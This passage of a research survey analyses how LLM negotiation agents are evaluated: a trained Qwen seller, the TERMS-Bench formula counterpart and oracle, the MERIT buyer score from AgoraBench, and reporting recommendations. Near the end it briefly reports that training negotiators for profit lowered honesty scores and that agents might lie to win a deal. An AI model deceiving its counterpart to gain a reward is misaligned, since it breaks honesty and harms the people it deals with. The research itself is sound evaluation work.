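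The 99.5% figure may overstate how well the seller had learned to infer buyers' budgets. With costs averaging 51% of the list price, earning 0.70 of the margin means selling at about 85% of the list price, which is more than the middle buyer could pay. A seller that refused to go below that price would sell only to the buyer with the highest budget, even if it couldn't tell the buyers apart.

### Five buyers and a lower deal rate

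A second test changed several things at once. The seller had five buyers and nine messages. The buyers chose their own opening offers, and each had a budget drawn independently from between 40% and 115% of the list price.

| Seller | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation | Sold to highest-budget buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 70.7% | 0.770 | 0.544 | 70.7% |
| Untrained Qwen | 73.7% | 0.186 | 0.137 | 56.4% |
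| GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.421 | 0.400 | 46.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.0% | 0.313 | 0.300 | 58.0% |

This market was easier for the other sellers, which all closed more deals than before. The trained seller closed fewer, about as many as its untrained version, but still earned the most per negotiation. The penalty for failing to agree would have to reach nearly 0.6 of the margin between cost and list price for GPT-5.1 to become the better seller.

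The researchers call the lower deal rate "strategic selectivity", meaning that the seller walked away from deals of little value. That would make sense while it still had messages left and other buyers to try. But at the end of the negotiation, refusing a profitable offer leaves it with nothing instead of a small gain. The deal rate does not show how many negotiations failed this way.

The seller may have overestimated its BATNA in the new market because, in training, one of its three buyers could always pay the full list price. With five independent budgets in the new range, the chance that no buyer can pay it is (0.6/0.75)⁵, or about 33%. A seller that held out for a full-price buyer would therefore sometimes be waiting for one who did not exist.

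The trained seller's advantage in the new market came mainly from price. With free opening offers, the buyer with the highest budget made the highest first offer 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off wrote to an average of 1.11 buyers and made 69.1% of its sales to the right one, almost the same as the trained seller's 70.7%. All the buyers came from three stages of the same training run, so the test provides little evidence about buyers that bargain differently.

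### Matching the payoff to the situation

A no-deal payoff of 0 suits a party whose limit already includes its alternatives, such as the bicycle buyer. It also suits a seller with several buyers, as long as the other buyers are part of the negotiation and the seller keeps its item if every conversation fails. A zero accurately measures what the agent gained, but it does not distinguish sensibly refusing a bad deal from missing a good one.

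A penalty for failing to agree represents a loss to the party that its reservation price does not include. Suppose a factory has to stop production if it cannot buy a part, but its reservation price reflects only what it normally pays for the part. The researchers should then include the loss from stopping production in the reward as a penalty. They could instead raise the reservation price by the same amount, but doing both would count the loss twice and lead the agent to overpay.

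A floor suits an agent under orders, such as a purchasing officer who may not sign a contract below a certain standard and gets no credit for refusing one. It is less suitable for a job applicant with another offer. If that offer is worth 0.3, the applicant still has 0.3 when the negotiation fails, so the no-deal payoff should be 0.3, with no separate punishment for weak deals.

The difference matters even for offers above the floor. Suppose the applicant has an offer worth 0.5 and could press for 0.8 at the risk of losing it. With a floor of 0.3 and failure scored at 0, pressing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 62.5% of the time. If failure is instead scored at 0.3, the value of the other job, a success rate above 40% is enough. An agent trained with the floor would refuse the worst offers but settle too easily for mediocre ones.

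## Measuring negotiators against a counterpart whose limits are known

Deng and colleagues could not tell whether the Craigslist buyer lost a deal because it had pushed too hard or because the seller would never have agreed, since the simulated seller had no minimum price. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, TERMS-Bench, that can distinguish these two cases. It replaces the usual second language model with a program, so the evaluator knows the counterpart's limit, its payoffs and the rule behind each of its replies. The agent under test sees only prices and messages.

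### A counterpart made of formulas

The agent plays buyer or seller and bargains over a single price for up to ten rounds. Before each negotiation, the program draws three hidden traits for the counterpart: a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas with some randomness then determine whether the counterpart accepts, leaves or makes a counteroffer. GPT-5.2 puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

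The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its limit. If an offer is within its limit, the probability that it accepts is

sigmoid(6 × margin + urgency − 2 × time left + effects of the agent's recent moves)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. The margin is how much better the offer is for the counterpart than its limit, as a share of the range of allowed prices, and the time left is 1 − √(round/10). Leaving aside the agent's recent moves, a counterpart with an urgency of 0.5 accepts an offer at its limit 30% of the time in round 1 and 62% of the time in round 10. An agent that insists on its own price until the end can therefore lose a deal even if its last offer is within the counterpart's limit.

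The counterparts come from six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent moves and in whether their tone reveals their stance. One family replies erratically, and another is mostly aggressive and always sounds threatening. Every agent faced the same 1,800 negotiations, including 600 in which no deal was possible.

### Comparison with an oracle

Because the formulas are known, Zhang and colleagues can calculate how well an ideal agent would do. Their oracle does not know the counterpart's hidden traits, but it knows the formulas and how likely each combination of traits is at the start. After every reply, it updates those probabilities. It then works backwards from the last round to find the best move, using

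value of an offer = average over possible traits of [P(accept) × gain + P(counteroffer) × value of the next round]

If the counterpart walks away, the agent gains nothing, so that outcome adds nothing to the value. The oracle also reads the counterpart's tone from the program's labels, while a real agent has to infer it from the wording.

To find out why a model falls short of the oracle, Zhang and colleagues first give it the oracle's probabilities for the hidden traits, and then the traits themselves. They attribute the first improvement to better inference, the second to the removal of uncertainty, and any remaining gap to control, meaning poor use of the information. For Claude Opus 4.7, inference accounts for 1% of the original gap, uncertainty for 130%, and control for −31%. They conclude that uncertainty is what limits this model.

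That conclusion rests on an uneven comparison. A model that has been told the traits knows more than the oracle, which has only probabilities, so it can beat the oracle while still bargaining imperfectly. When the model is instead given the same probabilities as the oracle, 99% of the gap remains for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models therefore fall short mostly because of how they bargain, even when they have the right beliefs about the counterpart. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the oracle also knows the counterpart's formulas, which no one has for a stranger.

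### Rankings that disagree

The table covers the 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible and gives benefits as shares of the surplus. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. The fixed rule in the last row moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation | Share of oracle's result |
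|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 | 67.7% |
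| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 22.2% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 42.7% |

Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model and the second-lowest benefit per negotiation. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than any model except GPT-4o-mini, but it got the best terms per deal and came closest to the oracle. Without GPT-4o-mini, the rank correlation between deal rate and benefit per negotiation is about −0.2, so deal rate is a poor predictor of how much the remaining models earn.

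Hard bargaining brought less benefit when there was little to divide. Zhang and colleagues sorted the negotiations into five levels of difficulty, rating a case harder if the surplus was narrow, the counterpart aggressive or the agent under more time pressure. From the easiest level to the hardest, GLM-5.1's benefit fell from 0.79 to 0.40 and its rank from second to ninth, while Doubao rose from twelfth to seventh.

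All 13 models also earned less from counterparts whose tone revealed their stance than from similar ones that always sounded neutral. The difference ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus. The paper suggests that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that threatening wording also made them negotiate worse.

In the 600 negotiations where no deal could satisfy both sides' limits, only Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one, and it did so once. Avoiding these deals is a modest achievement, because the counterpart never goes beyond its own limit and the agent only has to keep to its own. The models differed much more in whether they recognised that no deal was possible. Depending on the model, the agent itself ended between 6% and 100% of these negotiations, and nearly all the rest ended because the counterpart left or the rounds ran out.

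### The rule for walking away

The counterpart can leave from round 5 onwards, and only in response to an offer beyond its limit. For a seller, the shortfall is the distance between the offer and its limit, as a share of the range of allowed prices. That range is $100 wide in the main test, so an offer $5 too low has a shortfall of 0.05. The clock rises from 0 in round 5 to 1 in round 10. The seller leaves with probability

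sigmoid(−4.5 + 30 × shortfall + 1.5 × clock)

| Offer | Round | Sum inside the sigmoid | Probability of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 below the limit | 5 | −4.5 + 1.5 + 0 = −3 | 5% |
| $10 below the limit | 10 | −4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 0 | 50% |
| $20 below the limit | 10 | −4.5 + 6 + 1.5 = 3 | 95% |

In round 10, the rule affects only whether a failed negotiation counts as a walk-away or a timeout, because the seller would refuse the offer anyway and no rounds remain. The rule prevents deals in rounds 5 to 9, when the buyer could still have raised its offer. If the buyer stays $5 below the seller's limit throughout those rounds, the seller has a 37% chance of leaving before round 10. At $10 below, the chance is 83%.

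The designers chose the numbers that determine these probabilities. If they had set the weight on the shortfall to 60 instead of 30, a buyer $5 below the limit would face the same 83%, and the same offers would probably lead to fewer deals. Deng and colleagues blamed their buyer's lost deals on the seller's reduced willingness to deal, which in TERMS-Bench is something the designers set. Zhang and colleagues based the parts of the counterpart on bargaining research, but they did not estimate the numbers from human behaviour and do not present the counterpart as a model of people.

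The default rule for when a seller leaves ignores urgency and stance, so an aggressive seller leaves no sooner than a conciliatory one, and an urgent seller leaves no later than a less urgent one. The researchers omitted both because they already affect which offers the counterpart accepts and how fast it concedes, and letting them also affect when it leaves could give them too much influence. For example, in the last round, a seller with an urgency of 0.5 accepts an offer $10 above its limit 75% of the time. This falls to about 48% if the seller is aggressive and from the threatening family, and the buyer has been holding its price.

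However, no counterpart walks away from an acceptable offer, whereas some of the people dividing books, hats and balls did. Extreme offers in the first four rounds also carry no risk of a walk-away, so an agent trained on this counterpart could learn to rely on that. *PrefBench* (2026), which tests language models as sellers, includes patience and a walk-away threshold among each simulated buyer's hidden traits.

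The choice of scale also matters. In a second version of the test, Zhang and colleagues took prices from the Amazon dataset that Liu and colleagues also used. The typical surplus stayed about the same in dollars, but the range of allowed prices grew from $100 to a median of $1,694, so the surplus shrank from about 25% of the range to about 1.3%. The formulas stayed the same. If a buyer misses the seller's limit by the typical surplus in the last round, the seller leaves with a probability of 99% in the main test and 7% in the Amazon version.

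Generosity matters less in the Amazon version too. In round 5, a seller with an urgency of 0.5 accepts a price equal to its limit 48% of the time. If the offer gives the seller the whole of a typical surplus, the acceptance rate rises to 80% in the main test but only to 50% with Amazon prices. The ranking of the 11 models evaluated on both tests stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90, so it does not depend closely on these probabilities, but the deal rate of a newly trained agent might.

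### What people want from a buyer's agent

A known counterpart makes it possible to measure what an agent gains, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a gain. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked people to judge. They built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets with conditions such as a monopoly seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. In four of the markets, the buyer can choose among several similar products. Their score for a buyer, MERIT, is

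1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus, which measures the agent's utility from the price, is the buyer's share of the surplus when the seller's limit is its cost. Negotiation power is how far the price has fallen from the seller's first asking price, as a share of the gap between that asking price and the cost. The acquisition ratio compares the product bought with the one the buyer wanted, using a language model's numerical representations of the two. For a buyer who wants a DSLR camera, the DSLR scores 1, an ordinary digital camera 0.78 and a film camera 0.57. These scores reflect how similar the products are as text, which may not match how a particular buyer would rank them.

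To set the weights, Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read 20 pairs of conversations between language models and chose the better one from the buyer's point of view. In ten pairs, both buyers bargained for the product they wanted, and in the other ten the products differed. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who passed fewer than seven of ten attention checks, then chose the weights that best predicted the rest.

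MERIT predicted these choices better than profit did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that people will pay more for the product they want, but it does not show that they care about negotiation power for its own sake. When two buyers get the same product from the same asking price, the one who pays less has higher consumer surplus and negotiation power, so MERIT and profit always rank them the same way. MERIT's advantage must come from comparisons in which something else differed, most obviously the product.

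The survey also doesn't show how much people mind a failed negotiation. Its pairs, as Oh and colleagues describe them, compare one purchase with another, and the researchers assigned failure a score of 0, following a convention in economics. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the asking price is $550 and the buyer's limit is $500. Buying it for $450 scores 2.20. Buying it for $500 leaves the buyer no surplus but still scores 1.40, mostly because the buyer gets the camera it wanted. Failing to agree lowers the score from there as much as paying about $87 more than $500 would, in a negotiation with a total surplus of $100. An agent rewarded with MERIT would therefore have a strong incentive to close deals, and the survey gives no direct evidence that people want one that strong.

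Results against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller show the effect. The table compares a plain prompt that asks the buyer to reason before acting, the fixed price rule from Xia and colleagues, and a prompt that contains the MERIT formula.

| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Plain prompt | 99.6% | $22.60 | $22.50 | 1.849 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed price rule | 50.4% | $49.80 | $25.10 | 1.423 |
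| GPT-5.1 | MERIT prompt | 99.1% | $31.00 | $30.70 | 2.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain prompt | 99.8% | $6.10 | $6.10 | 1.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed price rule | 67.1% | $60.50 | $40.60 | 1.856 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT prompt | 99.8% | $19.60 | $19.60 | 1.778 |

With GPT-5.1, the fixed rule earned slightly more per negotiation than the plain prompt but had a much lower MERIT score, because half its negotiations failed. With Sonnet, the fixed rule lost a third of the deals but still had the highest profit and MERIT score. The MERIT prompt improved on the plain prompt for both models with almost no loss of deals, so the models had been conceding more than they needed to under the plain prompt.

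Oh and colleagues also trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to imitate the conversations people preferred. Where several products were available, its deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1% and its MERIT score from 0.986 to 1.459. With a single product, it barely changed. They did not use MERIT as a reward for reinforcement learning.

MERIT covers only buyers and has no term for honesty, although eight of the nine markets allow deception and, in other experiments, training for profit lowered honesty scores. Survey participants also read about someone else's purchase, and they might judge differently if their own agent had lost the camera or lied to get it.

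### What researchers should report

Anyone who trains a negotiator should publish at least the following:

- The deal rate over negotiations where a deal was possible, with agreements in the others counted separately. In TERMS-Bench, an agent that made every possible deal and avoided every impossible one would have a deal rate of only 67% over all 1,800 negotiations. Breaking its own limit would push that figure up. For the 188 Craigslist cases, nobody knows how many deals were possible.

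- Benefit per deal and benefit per negotiation, because failures change which deals enter the average. GPT-5.1 paid an average of $185 with the fixed price rule and $279 with the plain prompt. But the average limit on the products it bought also fell, from about $301 to $235, so roughly $67 of the $94 difference came from buying cheaper products.

- Refusals by each side, separately from timeouts. A buyer that drives sellers away has a different fault from one that runs out of rounds while a deal is still within reach, and both produce the same deal rate.

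- The number of loss-making deals, with the losses left in the average as negative values. In a version of TERMS-Bench with business costs, 32.6% of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money, yet its average margin was close to that of other weak agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* likewise measures how reliably agents avoid contracts that leave them worse off, separately from how much surplus they realise.

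- Results with counterparts not used in training, including people. A simulator's designer decides when it refuses, whether through a formula or through the choice of model and prompt. Neither TERMS-Bench nor AgoraBench had its agents bargain with people, and Zhang and colleagues leave human studies to future work.

- The uncertainty over repeated runs. TERMS-Bench ran each model once per case, and its 95% intervals for the two leading models overlap: 0.694 ± 0.014 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.686 ± 0.016 for GLM-5.1. Publishing the result of every case would allow a sharper comparison, since both faced the same ones. For a trained agent, researchers should repeat the training as well as the test.
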